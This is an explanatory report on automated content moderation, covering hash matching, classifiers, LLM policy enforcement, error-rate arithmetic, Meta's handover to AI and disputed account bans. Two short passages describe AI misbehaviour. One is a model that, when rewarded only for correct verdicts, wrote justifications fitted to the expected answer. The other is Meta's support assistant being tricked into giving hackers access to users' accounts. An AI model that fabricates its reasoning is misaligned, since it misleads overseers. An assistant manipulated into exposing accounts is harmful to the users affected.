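# Automated content moderation and how its decisions can be explained, appealed and corrected

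## How software decides what stays online

Content moderation means deciding what may stay on an online platform and how many people see it. A platform moderates when it removes a post, hides it, ranks it lower, labels it, stops it earning advertising money or suspends the account that posted it. Companies write most of the rules, and laws add more. Software now makes many of these decisions. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, reports in *How technology detects violations* that it removes millions of posts and accounts a day, most of them automatically and often before anyone has seen them.

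There are good reasons to automate moderation. No workforce could read everything that people upload to a large platform, and some harms, such as a video of child abuse, get worse with every hour of delay. Some laws also set deadlines that human reviewers would struggle to meet. The work also harms the people who do it. In 2019 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, wrote of outsourced moderators who reportedly earned as little as $6 a day, and of others who described traumatic conditions. EFF has criticised automated moderation for years, but in July 2026 it named relief for these workers as automation's main benefit, while noting that the people who label material to train the software see much the same images. One participant in the discussions behind the Global Network Initiative's *Content Moderation, Human Rights Due Diligence, and Government Demands*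 (2025) said that shared lists of forbidden files carry real risks to human rights, but that refusing to use them probably carries larger ones, above all for children.

### Matching known files

Some of the earliest automated filters searched posts for forbidden words. Platforms still use such filters, though a small spelling change can defeat them. Another early method, hash matching, looks for copies of files already identified as forbidden. Software computes a short digital fingerprint of a file, called a hash, and compares it with a stored list of hashes of forbidden files. Kayyali (2025), in *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation*, traces the method from YouTube's copyright system of 2007, through Microsoft's PhotoDNA of 2009 for child sexual abuse images, to a database of terrorist material that several large companies announced in 2016.

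A perceptual hash changes only slightly when a picture changes slightly, so it can find altered copies, whereas a cryptographic hash changes completely if a single pixel changes and finds only exact copies. *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022), by the British communications regulator Ofcom, gives a simple example of a perceptual hash. The software turns a photograph grey, shrinks it and divides it into a grid of five squares by five. It averages the brightness of each square, then writes 1 if the square is brighter than the average of all the squares and 0 if it is darker, producing a string of 25 digits. A copy saved at lower quality might differ in one or two digits. The platform decides how many differences still count as a match. Allowing more differences catches more altered copies, but also more innocent pictures that happen to produce a similar string.

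Hash matching compares only how whole images look. Ofcom gives the example that two very similar photographs of different hamburgers may match, while two very different photographs of the same hamburger should not. A hash also cannot distinguish a terrorist group's video from a news report or human rights archive that contains the same footage, and the Global Network Initiative's participants described lawful documentation of abuses disappearing for this reason. The list of hashes is also hard to check. Where possessing the original files is a crime, outsiders may be unable to find out why a hash is on the list or whether someone added it by mistake.

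### Scoring new posts

Hash matching can't identify a post that nobody has seen before, so platforms use classifiers for new posts. People first label many thousands of posts as violations or not, following written guidelines. A program then adjusts its internal numbers, or weights, until its output agrees with the labels as often as possible. It can then score a new post for how likely it is to be a violation. A well-known example is Perspective, which scores comments for toxicity. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the de facto standard for measuring toxicity in research. Jigsaw, the Google unit that makes Perspective, will close it on 31 December 2026 because AI has advanced and demand has fallen, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

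A platform acts on a post when its score exceeds a threshold that someone has chosen. The score does little to explain the decision. A score of 0.93 means roughly that the post resembles posts that annotators once marked as violations, but nothing in the model's weights ties that resemblance to a particular clause of the rules. Palla, Redondo García and colleagues (2025) point out in *Policy-as-Prompt* that annotators disagree with one another, and that a platform can seldom afford to relabel old examples when it revises its rules. A classifier may therefore keep applying the old policy.

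### Models that apply a written policy

A large language model (LLM), which is trained on huge amounts of text, removes the need for that labelled collection. The platform puts the policy and the post in the model's instructions and asks whether the post breaks the policy. Staff can change the rule by editing its text. Meta was already using LLMs for a second opinion on some removals in January 2025 and has since begun a much larger move to AI enforcement.

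*Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025), a study from Meta, describes how a language model can judge content. The model receives the task instruction, the policy and the content, which in the sample prompt includes the user's name, biography, stated country, follower count and recent posts. It returns its reasoning, a verdict, and a probability that the content breaks the policy. The system treats the content as a violation if that probability is at or above a threshold. As with earlier technology, engineers set this threshold to achieve a chosen balance of errors.

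Detailed rules improve the results. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, tested several models on posts from the social network Bluesky. When they added detailed exceptions and scope notes to a bare list of forbidden categories, the models flagged roughly half as many posts and came closer to human judgement. The exact wording and formatting also matter. Palla and colleagues cite experiments in which replacing paragraphs with bullet points, or changing the capitalization, altered a model's output, and *Case as Judge* (2026) says that a small change of wording can reverse a moderation decision on the same post. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) objects more broadly that moderation depends on context, time and intention, and that a model trained on past language misrepresents how a community talks now.

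Unlike a classifier, an LLM can write a paragraph of reasons for its decision, but it is much less certain that the paragraph describes how the LLM reached that decision. When Liu and colleagues rewarded a model only for correct verdicts, its explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50, and it increasingly wrote justifications to fit the expected answer. Its reasoning improved when they also rewarded the quality of the reasoning, judged by a second model or against human-written criteria. They also note that moderation has no equivalent of a compiler, which can automatically check each step of computer code.

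### From score to action

Meta's *How enforcement technology works* describes one model that predicts whether a post is, for example, hate speech, and a separate system that decides whether to delete the post, demote it or send it to a person. Kayyali describes hate speech classifiers that sent a post to a human reviewer at moderate confidence and removed it automatically only at very high confidence. Other classifiers put a warning screen over graphic images. Demotion is the hardest of these actions for a user to notice, because the post stays up but reaches fewer people. People often call demotion a shadow ban when the platform has not told the user about it.

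A person may look at a post before the platform acts, if the software puts it in a review queue, or afterwards, if the user appeals, but neither is certain. A report from another user does not guarantee human review either. According to Axios' *Facebook's content-review black hole* (2023), Facebook was closing some reports in 2023 with a message that it had too many to review. People also check samples of past decisions to see how well the system works. Ofcom's *Draft Guidance on appropriate proportion of human review for intimate image abuse* (2026) separates these checks from review of individual cases because they are meant to find patterns of error, not to settle complaints. A company can therefore truthfully claim that humans oversee its system even if no one saw a particular user's post.

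Britain's new rules on intimate images shared without consent show how a regulator can specify when human review is needed. Under Ofcom's *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026), a platform should have a person review the first match with an unverified hash, but may take down later matches immediately if it has enough confidence in the technology. A mistake in that first review could therefore spread to every later copy. Under the draft, platforms should also get incorrect hashes removed from the lists they use. Ofcom has since issued the amended codes, with effect from 30 September, according to Global Dating Insights' *Ofcom strengthens rules on non consensual intimate images*.

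### How a 99% accurate system gets most removals wrong

Suppose that users publish 1,000,000 posts and that 5,000 of them break the rules. A system that catches 90% of the violations and wrongly flags 1% of the permitted posts will remove 4,500 posts that break the rules and 9,950 of the 995,000 permitted posts. Those 9,950 are false positives, which are permitted posts that the system treats as violations.

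Recall is the share of all real violations that the system flags, here 4,500 out of 5,000, or 90%. Precision is the share of flagged posts that are real violations, here 4,500 out of 14,450, or 31%, so more than two-thirds of removals are wrong. The system's owner can still advertise it as 99% accurate, because it judged 989,550 of the million posts correctly. A program that removed nothing would be 99.5% accurate, because only 5,000 of the posts are violations.

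The cause is the base rate, the share of posts that break the rules in the first place. Permitted posts outnumber violations by 199 to 1, and a small error rate on a very large group produces more mistakes than there are violations to find. Moving the threshold does not escape this. It exchanges one kind of error for the other, as in these invented but plausible settings for the same million posts:

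| Threshold | Violations removed | Violations missed | Permitted posts removed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4,900 | 100 | 29,850 | 14% |
| Middle (the example above) | 4,500 | 500 | 9,950 | 31% |
| High | 3,000 | 2,000 | 995 | 75% |

Which row is best depends on the harm. Most people would accept a low threshold for child abuse images, at least if a person checks the matches, but not for rude jokes. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta's filters would need much higher confidence before they removed anything. That was a move down the table, towards fewer wrongful removals and more violations left up. The British code on intimate images treats the threshold as a decision that a company must be able to defend, so platforms should record in writing how they balanced precision against recall and review that balance at least every six months.

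Measurements on real posts show the same trade-off. Majumdar and colleagues took 1,000 random Bluesky posts and judged 27 of them (2.7%) to be violations. Bluesky's own system, a mix of software and human moderators, made no false accusations but missed nearly nine in ten violations (precision 1.00, recall 0.12). Google's Gemini 3.5, given the full policy, had a recall of 0.67 and a precision of 0.55, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had a recall of 0.58 and a precision of 0.31. These figures are rough because the sample contained so few violations. Precision would also be lower on a platform with fewer violations. If only 0.5% of posts were violations, as in the example above, Gemini's precision would drop below 20% at the same error rates.

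Companies tend to publish other numbers. Meta says that, in most categories, its technology finds more than 90% of the content Meta acts on before anyone reports it. That figure measures whether the technology or a user found the post first, and it would be just as high if half the removals were mistakes. Critics' numbers also need careful reading. *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (York and McSherry, 2026) cites leaked Facebook documents according to which algorithms for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted non-violent Arabic content 77% of the time. This probably means that 77 of every 100 deletions were mistakes, which would put precision at 23%, somewhat worse than in the worked example. It could also mean that the system deleted 77 of every 100 harmless Arabic posts, but that is much less likely, because very little Arabic content would then have remained on Facebook.

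### Who removed it, and whether that is censorship

Over-removal is the removal of posts that neither the law nor the platform's own rules forbid, regardless of who decides to remove them. Whether it should be called censorship is a separate question, and the answer often depends on who made the decision.

A government may block a site or order a platform to delete a post because of its message, which almost everyone calls state censorship. A platform may also delete doubtful material without being ordered to, because it could be fined or held liable for leaving up something illegal. Or a company may forbid something lawful, such as nudity, because it wants a certain kind of site.

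People who reserve the word "censorship" for governments argue that users can go to another site if one turns them away, and that a company's choice of what to carry is itself a form of expression. Others think this understates the power of a few very large companies. York and McSherry wrote in a 2019 article, quoted in Boing Boing (2019), that "censorship must be rare and well-justified, particularly by tech giants". Some of the Global Network Initiative's participants likewise called "moderation" a euphemism.

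The categories also overlap in practice. A government can let companies know what it expects, and the companies can write those expectations into their software or terms of service. The user then receives a notice about a breach of community rules that doesn't mention the government's role. If censorship means the suppression of speech by someone with power over its circulation, all three situations can qualify. The facts worth establishing are who acted and what would have happened to the platform if it had refused.

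### The parts of accountability

The best-known statement of what platforms owe their users is the Santa Clara Principles. Human rights groups, advocates and academics drew them up in 2018 and named them after the Californian town where they first met. Fourteen organisations wrote a fuller version in 2021. Accountability, as the Principles and later law treat it, has several parts:

- Notice. The platform tells the user that it has acted, and against which post. The 2018 text covered only removals and suspensions; the 2021 text includes demotion.
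- Reasons. The user learns which clause the post broke, how the platform found it (a user's report, for example, or automated detection) and whether a state was involved.
- Appeal. A person who took no part in the first decision, and who knows the language and the culture, looks again. The user can add information and gets an answer with reasons.
- Independent review. Someone outside the company decides. The Principles mention this only as something that may become important in the long term.
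- Audit. Outsiders examine the system as a whole. The Principles encourage companies to allow this periodically, and ask them to publish success rates for automated processes by language and type of content.
- Remedy. The platform puts the mistake right. Usually that means restoring the post or the account, although some groups in the consultation on the Santa Clara Principles also wanted platforms to give wrongly removed posts extra visibility afterwards.

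A user who knows which clause of the rules a post was removed under can appeal by arguing that the post did not break it. But the user cannot find out that, for example, two in three removals are wrong. The company's appeal statistics will not show the error rate either, since many people never appeal. Measuring it requires an audit that checks a sample of all removals.

Under the Principles, companies should use automation to remove content or suspend accounts only when they have "sufficiently high confidence" in its quality and accuracy. The Principles do not specify a measure or a threshold. The system in the worked example could pass if judged by its 99% accuracy and fail badly if judged by its 31% precision, so the condition does little to constrain companies until someone specifies which measure applies.

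Twelve companies, including Apple, Facebook, Twitter and YouTube, endorsed the first version of the Santa Clara Principles, but only Reddit had fully implemented it by the time of the 2021 consultation report. In a note to regulators, the coalition behind the principles asked governments not to copy the text into law. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022 nevertheless requires online platforms to give reasons for their moderation decisions and handle complaints, and requires the very largest to undergo audits.

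## Meta's handover of moderation to AI and the disputed account bans

In March 2020, as Covid-19 spread, YouTube sent many of its roughly 10,000 human reviewers home and let software remove videos that a person would normally have checked first. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) explains that the company could have limited removals to what its remaining reviewers could handle, which would have kept accuracy high but left more harmful videos online. Instead, it let the software remove more videos, knowing that some permitted ones would be taken down too. It knowingly accepted lower accuracy for violent extremism and child safety, where removals more than tripled.

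The table compares the first quarter of 2020, when reviewers were at work most of the time, with the second. The appeal numbers come from Tubefilter (2020), a site that covers online video, and the number of videos reinstated in the second quarter comes from Search Engine Journal. The number reinstated in the first quarter is calculated from the other figures.

| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
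|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |
| Videos reinstated on appeal | about 41,000 | about 160,000 |

Half of the appeals succeeded, but the share of removals that were mistakes was probably lower, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal. Video owners appealed against just under 3% of removals in both quarters, but their success rate doubled, which suggests the software was making more mistakes. The comparison isn't perfect, because YouTube had stopped issuing strikes (formal warnings that count towards losing a channel) for most removals without human review, so owners had less reason to appeal.

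By September YouTube was bringing reviewers back. Neal Mohan, then its chief product officer, told the Financial Times that machines "couldn't be as precise as humans", and that YouTube relied on trained people for decisions about hate speech, medical misinformation and harassment, as Tubefilter reported. YouTube also needed reviewers to keep the software accurate, because their decisions train it. In a normal quarter, reviewers also clear millions of videos that the software has wrongly flagged.

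Meta now plans a permanent shift to AI moderation, similar to the one YouTube made in an emergency but with much better technology. YouTube accepted more wrongful removals in order to miss fewer violations. Meta says its new models reduce both kinds of error. This is possible in principle, because a better model can distinguish violations from permitted posts more accurately.

### From fewer removals to AI-first enforcement

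Meta first moved in the opposite direction from YouTube. In January 2025, Zuckerberg announced that filters would need higher confidence before removing anything. Meta then reported in its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) that it had halved its enforcement mistakes in the United States. Three months later, its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the reduction at more than 75%.

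Some of that improvement came from removing fewer posts. Total removals fell by as much as 50%, according to EMARKETER's *Meta's content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* (2025), and removing half as many posts with the same precision halves the number of mistakes. The 75% reduction in mistakes suggests that precision rose as well, though the two figures may not cover the same countries and months. The pullback probably had a downside too. Social Media Today pointed out that Meta's own detection of bullying and harassment had dropped by 20%, which left more of it for users to find. Meta responded that violating content had remained about as common as before in most categories.

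The company then began testing LLMs for enforcement, and on 19 March 2026 it announced that it would use them much more widely. In *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI*, Meta (2026) says AI will take on repetitive reviews of graphic content, and areas such as drug sales and scams where offenders keep changing their tactics. The new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas the company previously covered about 80 languages. Meta would also rely less on outside contractors, which have included Accenture, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026).

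People would still write the rules, train and evaluate the models, and make the most consequential decisions. In its announcement, Meta says only that people will "continue to play a key role" in decisions on appeals against disabled accounts. On a Transparency Center page about the same plan, Meta says that its expert teams make the final decision on these appeals. This is a much firmer promise, because it puts a person on each appeal.

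Before a model makes real decisions, Meta compares its judgements with those of the company's most experienced reviewers. The model must meet accuracy benchmarks and consistently do better than existing methods in all of Meta's tests. After release, staff monitor its accuracy and can adjust it. This is a sensible procedure, but Meta's description leaves out the benchmarks, so readers can't tell how demanding they are.

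In March Meta expected the change to take "the next few years", but by June LLMs had already replaced half of all requests for human review. Meta wanted them to handle 90% of moderation tasks for certain types of content by the end of 2026, according to a Financial Times report summarised in heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, describes the same target as covering the vast majority of posts and ads. Despite that headline, the 90% refers to review tasks, not employees.

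LLMs are now taking over work that used to go to people, including many of the doubtful cases. Meta trained the LLMs partly on reviewers' past decisions in appeals, according to heise online. The models can therefore learn from corrections of earlier mistakes, but they may also learn the reviewers' own errors. If people decide far fewer cases, Meta will also have fewer new human decisions to train the next model on, a problem that is easy to foresee from YouTube's account of 2020.

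Sources told the Financial Times that the main motive for the handover was to save billions of dollars and help pay for Meta's investments in AI. Some employees thought the company was moving too quickly, had too few ways to measure performance, and was blocking or hiding harmless posts. Meta denied that cost was the motive and rejected the criticism of its measurements.

### Meta's test results

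Meta justifies the change largely with its own tests. In March it reported that one system stopped 5,000 attempts a day to trick people out of their login details, none of which its review teams had caught. Another system found more than twice as much prohibited sexual solicitation as the reviewers did, with an error rate more than 60% lower. A third cut user reports about impersonation of the most imitated celebrities by over 80%.

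These are large improvements, but they come from early tests on selected problems. The scam figure also covers only successes, so nobody can calculate the system's precision without knowing how many honest messages or accounts it blocked. Meta said that a tool for spotting fake shopping sites, once tested more broadly, reduced views of ads containing scams and other serious violations by a more modest 7%.

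By the summer Meta was citing a broader comparison, in which its AI systems made 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers on average and found 10% more violations. For example, human reviewers might remove 1,000 posts, of which 900 are violations and 100 are mistakes. If "mistakes" means wrongful removals, an AI system with the advantage Meta describes would remove 990 violations and 87 permitted posts. The share of removals that were correct would rise from 90% to about 92%. That improvement would be worthwhile, especially if it also spared people from watching disturbing material, but about one removal in 12 would still be wrong.

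An average can also hide large differences. A system could do much better than people on English-language scams and worse on political satire in Amharic, and still make 13% fewer mistakes overall.

### Why 0.1% and 10% can describe the same mistakes

In December 2025 Meta published worldwide figures on wrongful removals for the first time. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), the company wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted on Facebook and Instagram between July and September. The same report states that about one in ten removals was a mistake.

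The first percentage is so small because it is a share of everything posted, which Meta puts at hundreds of billions of items. If the total was 200 billion, 0.1% of it would be 200 million wrongful removals in a quarter, or more than two million a day, but the real number was lower. Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'* reports Meta's own estimates as upwards of 36.5 million on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram. Together they come to 52.7 million, or about 570,000 a day.

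Almost any system would look good by this measure. Meta removed less than 1% of all content, so the share wrongly removed would have been below 1% even if every removal had been a mistake.

The one-in-ten figure is more useful to someone whose post has disappeared. It comes from precision, which Meta estimated at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. But this is also an average, and most of what it covers is spam. According to Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025), the company acts on hundreds of millions of pieces of spam on Facebook each quarter, but on fewer than 10 million posts for violence and incitement. If it removed 300 million pieces of spam with 92% precision and 10 million posts for violence and incitement with only 50% precision, overall precision would still be almost 91%, even though half of the removals for violence and incitement would be mistakes. Meta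 measures precision separately for different kinds of violation when it estimates the number of mistakes, but its headline figures combine them.

A software fault can change the error rate very quickly. In the last quarter of 2025, a bug more than doubled the number of false positives for "a very brief period", according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). Meta's summary gives neither the length of that period nor the number of posts affected. If the usual rate was close to the previous quarter's, the bug added more than half a million wrongful removals a day. Human reviewers also make many mistakes, but thousands of them are unlikely to start making the same one at the same time.

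The most recent figures are better for Meta. Precision was around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of June 2026, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). LLMs had by then taken over half of the requests for human review, yet these averages show no sign of the kind of deterioration that YouTube's appeals suggested in 2020, and Instagram's precision had improved since the previous autumn. This is the best published evidence that the handover has not made wrongful removals of posts more common overall.

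### Accounts disabled by mistake

Both of Meta's error measures count pieces of content, so neither gives the share of account bans that were mistakes. Losing an account is usually much worse than losing a post, because the owner can lose years of photographs, contacts and private groups, and sometimes a business.

Complaints about wrongful bans began before the March 2026 plan. In the summer of 2025 the BBC described several users whom Meta had banned without telling them which post broke the rules, and more than 36,000 people had signed a petition about such bans, according to a summary on Slashdot. The BBC understood that a human moderator had checked one man's case in June and upheld the ban. Instagram restored his account and apologised at the end of July, then banned him again within hours of the BBC's questions to Meta's press office.

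For *Facebook, Instagram pages disabled after being wrongly accused of 'child endangerment'*, Knowles (2026) spoke to account holders in four cases in the Chicago area. All of them said Meta had wrongly accused them of endangering children. One, Natalie Martinez, lost contact with a support group for her daughter's diabetes.

Appealing can be difficult too. A researcher told the Oversight Board (2026), which Meta created to review its moderation decisions, that users had found appeal buttons that did not work or led to a blank page. A reader told AARP, an American organisation for older people, that Meta had answered an appeal "within minutes" with a permanent ban. Careful human review is unlikely in that time, but the reader had no way to find out what had happened.

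*Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a New York Times investigation into bans of this kind, published in July 2026. Camille Hanson and her husband, based in Portugal, taught English through accounts with nearly a million followers. In March Meta flagged the accounts for deletion under its rules on fraud and deception. Hanson appealed, and a week later Meta rejected the appeal and told her she could not request another review. According to Notebookcheck, Meta never identified the post at fault. Meta eventually apologised in an email, quoted by the technology blog KOCPC, and said that the account did comply with the rules.

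Hackers seized the accounts of Athenia Rodney, who has run the group JuneteenthNY for 17 years, and Meta then banned the accounts over alleged child exploitation material. She sent identity documents, complained to the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn, but she got her accounts back only after the Times intervened. Meta restored another user's account, banned it again days later for alleged copyright infringement, and then restored it a second time. By then more than 60,000 people had signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a person review appeals.

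Daniel Roberts, a spokesman for Meta, replied that the company's older tools had banned all five accounts the Times raised. He cited the 13% and 10% figures as evidence that the new systems do better. If he is right, these cases are poor evidence against LLMs, but they are still good evidence of a faulty appeals process, because the users' main complaint was that Meta would not correct its mistakes. Meta says a person makes the final decision on disabled accounts. In Hanson's appeal, either a person upheld a ban that Meta later admitted was wrong, or software made the decision and Meta did not follow its stated procedure.

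Meta's new support assistant was meant to make the process easier. The company says it usually responds in under five seconds and can help users see why Meta removed their content, learn how to appeal and follow what happens next. Most people who gave feedback reported a good experience. But explanations are of limited use to someone who needs a decision reversed. TechRadar's *'It feels almost sick to me'*, published in October 2026, reports that Jasmine Ault lost 20 years of personal data when Meta disabled her accounts and found only chatbots to talk to.

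Earlier in 2026, hackers tricked Meta's AI support assistant into giving them access to other people's Instagram accounts, about 20,000 according to Hutchinson and 34,000 according to Constantin. Rodney's case shows how the theft of an account can lead to a wrongful ban, though nothing links the theft of her accounts to the assistant.

Users in the EU have legal routes of appeal that most others lack. The Oversight Board has also criticised the bans. Poynter's *A hyperlocal news page falls victim to Facebook's AI* (2026) quotes Michael McConnell, a member of the Board, who called them inexplicable and "unexplained".

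### What Meta's employees describe

As these complaints accumulated, Meta announced in May 2026 that it would cut 8,000 jobs, including some on the integrity teams that deal with abuse of its platforms, according to APC's *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* (2026). APC, a network of digital rights organisations, fears that users in the Global South will suffer most, because Meta's earlier failures there allowed online abuse to turn into persecution offline.

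A Reuters investigation in August found that Meta had overestimated how much work AI could take over. As The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%* recounts, senior managers drew up a plan in January to give AI agents much of the work of thousands of employees. They considered cutting many teams by as much as 60%, then abandoned the most aggressive part of the plan when the technology fell short of expectations. The plan concerned Meta's workforce in general, so it is only indirect evidence about moderation, but it gives some reason for caution about the company's other forecasts of what AI can replace.

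Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, summarises what employees told the Guardian in November about moderation. They described "skeleton teams", some with only half or two-thirds of their former staff. One employee had repeatedly tried to contact colleagues about a problem, then found that their teams no longer existed. The employees said that AI systems misunderstood nuance, particularly outside English, and often removed permitted posts. They added that it had become harder to reach anyone who could correct a complicated mistake, even for users who knew somebody at Meta.

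These employees can see things that outsiders can't, and like banned users, they say it is hard to get a mistake corrected. But they gave no error rates, and people whose colleagues have lost their jobs to a new system may notice its failures more than its successes. Meta gave the Guardian the same 13% and 10% figures, said that users could appeal, and called claims of political bias in its enforcement baseless.

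Both accounts can be true. A model may make fewer mistakes than people on average while the remaining mistakes become harder to correct, because the company has dismissed many of the people who used to correct them. Meta's claim to cover languages spoken by 98% of people online also doesn't contradict the complaint about languages other than English. The claim describes which languages the systems operate in, and Meta did not publish accuracy figures for each language alongside it.

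### What outsiders cannot check

Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains how the company measures its error rate. Meta samples the content it has acted on and has people label each item as a real violation or not. Sometimes two people label the same item, and a third decides if they disagree. The method is reasonable, but Meta chooses the samples, supplies the labels and interprets its own rules. The measurement covers only "the majority of enforcement actions", and outsiders can't check whether mistakes are more common in the rest.

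They know even less about the comparison with human reviewers. In its public statements about the 13% figure, Meta doesn't say how many posts were tested, which languages and policies were involved, or how it was decided who was right when a model and a reviewer disagreed. It also doesn't make clear whether a missed violation counts as a mistake. A researcher would need all of this, and preferably the posts themselves, to repeat the test.

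There is no available figure for the share of account bans that are wrong, and journalists can't supply one. They hear from people who believe they are innocent and are determined enough to contact a newspaper, and they usually can't inspect everything a disabled account had posted. The petition's 60,000 signatures show that many people are angry, but some signatories may have broken the rules, and many wrongly banned users will never have heard of the petition. An independent reviewer could estimate the share from a random sample of disabled accounts, with access to the posts and messages that led to each ban.

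Hanson, a banned user, similarly could not have found out on her own whether an old classifier or a new LLM had flagged her, or whether a person had read her appeal. Only Meta could say that its older tools were responsible, and it did so after a newspaper asked.

Meta may even change the model without users knowing. According to heise online, Meta had been using Google's Gemini for moderation and then told employees to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. If the two models have the same precision but make mistakes on different posts, the switch could change whose accounts are wrongly banned without changing Meta's published average.

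## Experiments in which equally accurate models disagree about the same post

Two models that are each 90% accurate can give opposite verdicts on anywhere from 0% to 20% of posts. Suppose each model judges the same 1,000 posts and gets 100 wrong. If they are wrong about the same 100 posts, they agree on everything. If their mistakes don't overlap, they disagree on 200 posts, because each model is right about the 100 that the other gets wrong. If their mistakes were statistically independent, they would disagree on 18% of posts (2 × 0.1 × 0.9).

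Computer scientists call disagreement between equally accurate models predictive multiplicity. Whether a post was removed may have depended on which of two such models the platform happened to use, and the platform could truthfully report 90% accuracy with either one.

### One classifier trained 40 times

Earlier researchers had found predictive multiplicity in models that predict people's incomes or whether offenders will reoffend. Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, measured it in software that detects toxic posts. They compared eight popular classifiers and chose the most accurate. They then trained its underlying language model, a small one called RoBERTa, 40 times on the same data, a collection of statements called ToxiGen. They changed only the random seed, an arbitrary number from which a computer generates its random choices.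 The seed determined some of the model's starting weights and the order of the training examples.

The researchers discarded five models that did worse than the original and tested the other 35 on four collections of toxic and harmless statements. Two models picked at random disagreed on an average of 8.3% of statements. On 34.2% of statements, at least one of the 35 models disagreed with the rest. In a second experiment, with 16 versions of another classifier, the corresponding figures were 6.9% and 23.9%.

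On the disputed statements, the models split about 30 to five on average, so most seeds led to the same verdict. Gomez and colleagues therefore overstate the randomness when they compare the disagreement to a judge who flips a coin in a third of all cases. The 34% share of disputed statements also depends on how many models the researchers trained, because each extra model can add disputed statements but can't remove any. For a platform choosing between two models, the 8.3% figure is more useful.

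The test material was also unusually hard. The original classifier labeled 83% of ToxiGen statements correctly, but only 58% to 68% of those in the other three collections. Pairs of retrained models disagreed on 6.8% of ToxiGen statements. Two models that are each wrong 17% of the time could disagree on as many as a third, so if the retrained models were as accurate as the original, any two of them shared roughly four-fifths of their mistakes.

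Some disagreement between models is understandable, since people also find some statements hard to judge. Gomez and colleagues found that the models disagreed more often about statements that had divided human labellers, but the models also disagreed about some statements that every labeller had judged the same way.

The models disagreed more about statements targeting some groups than others. The researchers sorted statements by the group they targeted, not by who wrote them. The ToxiGen models disagreed about 35% of anti-LGBTQ statements, compared with about 30% of statements attacking women or men. The second set of models disagreed about racist statements more than twice as often as sexist ones. Elsewhere the paper gives 38% for statements about race and 20% for sexist ones, which is slightly less than twice, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Some groups' protection from abuse therefore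 depends more on chance than others' does.

### Tests of newer models

The best evidence that this disagreement has become smaller comes from Majumdar and colleagues, who gave current models Bluesky's written policy. They measured how often two open models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, gave the same labels, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Agreement was 0.78 on posts that Bluesky had already labelled, and higher on the other posts. Changing the amount of detail in the policy left 95% to 96% of a model's predictions unchanged.

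However, high agreement is easier to reach when most posts are harmless. The precision and recall that Majumdar and colleagues report for 1,000 random posts imply that Gemini 3.5 flagged about 33 and GPT-5.6 about 50. Both models judged more than 95% of the posts correctly. Even if GPT-5.6 flagged every post that Gemini did, the models disagreed on about 17, which is less than 2% of all posts but about a third of those that GPT-5.6 flagged.

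Changing the wording of a policy can have the same effect as changing the random seed. Palla and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to check 2,115 requests for music playlists, using several versions of the same rules. Averaged over five runs, a version with altered punctuation was 78.90% accurate and a more concise one 78.97%, but the two gave different verdicts on some requests. An engineer who compared only their accuracy would have no reason to prefer either version, and might not notice that the choice affected anyone.

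Instructions unrelated to the rules can also change a model's decisions. In *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?* (2025), researchers told four language models to adopt one of 16 personality types before identifying hate speech, and the labels changed with the personality. But most of the models were small, and their labels often differed from the human ones in more than 70% of cases, so the result is weak evidence of how a competent moderator would behave.

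Running the same model again usually changes much less. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) ran several models three times on each post and asked them to explain their decisions. Three of the models wrote essentially identical explanations each time, and GPT-4o's varied only slightly. The researchers caution that these runs are not independent attempts. A platform that reruns the same model on appeal therefore does not get a second opinion.

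Differences between companies' products can be much larger. *Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) tested seven systems on more than 1.3 million artificial English sentences. The average score for hateful sentences ranged from 0.51 for Perspective to 0.94 for Mistral's moderation service. Part of that gap may reflect different scales, since Mistral's service appeared to flag posts above 0.63 and OpenAI's above 0.40. But different scales can't explain why positive sentences about "alt-right members" averaged 0.957 on Mistral's service and 0.000 on GPT-4o.

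Fasching and Lelkes did not select systems of equal accuracy, so some of the disagreement may arise because some products are less accurate than others. Their seven systems agreed most about attacks on people's sexual orientation, whereas Gomez and colleagues had found relatively high disagreement on that subject. Which groups face the most unpredictable decisions seems to depend on the models and the test sentences.

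### Why a single decision is hard to contest

A score doesn't give users a reason they can dispute. Chance and Chang tested ShieldGemma, a Google model that returns only the probability that a post breaks a policy. They added an exception to the policy for reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves with pride or affection. The average score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and by 0.06 for insulting ones. The change let more reclaimed uses through, partly because it made the model more lenient towards everything. A user who saw only the new score for one post could not tell whether the model had applied the exception.

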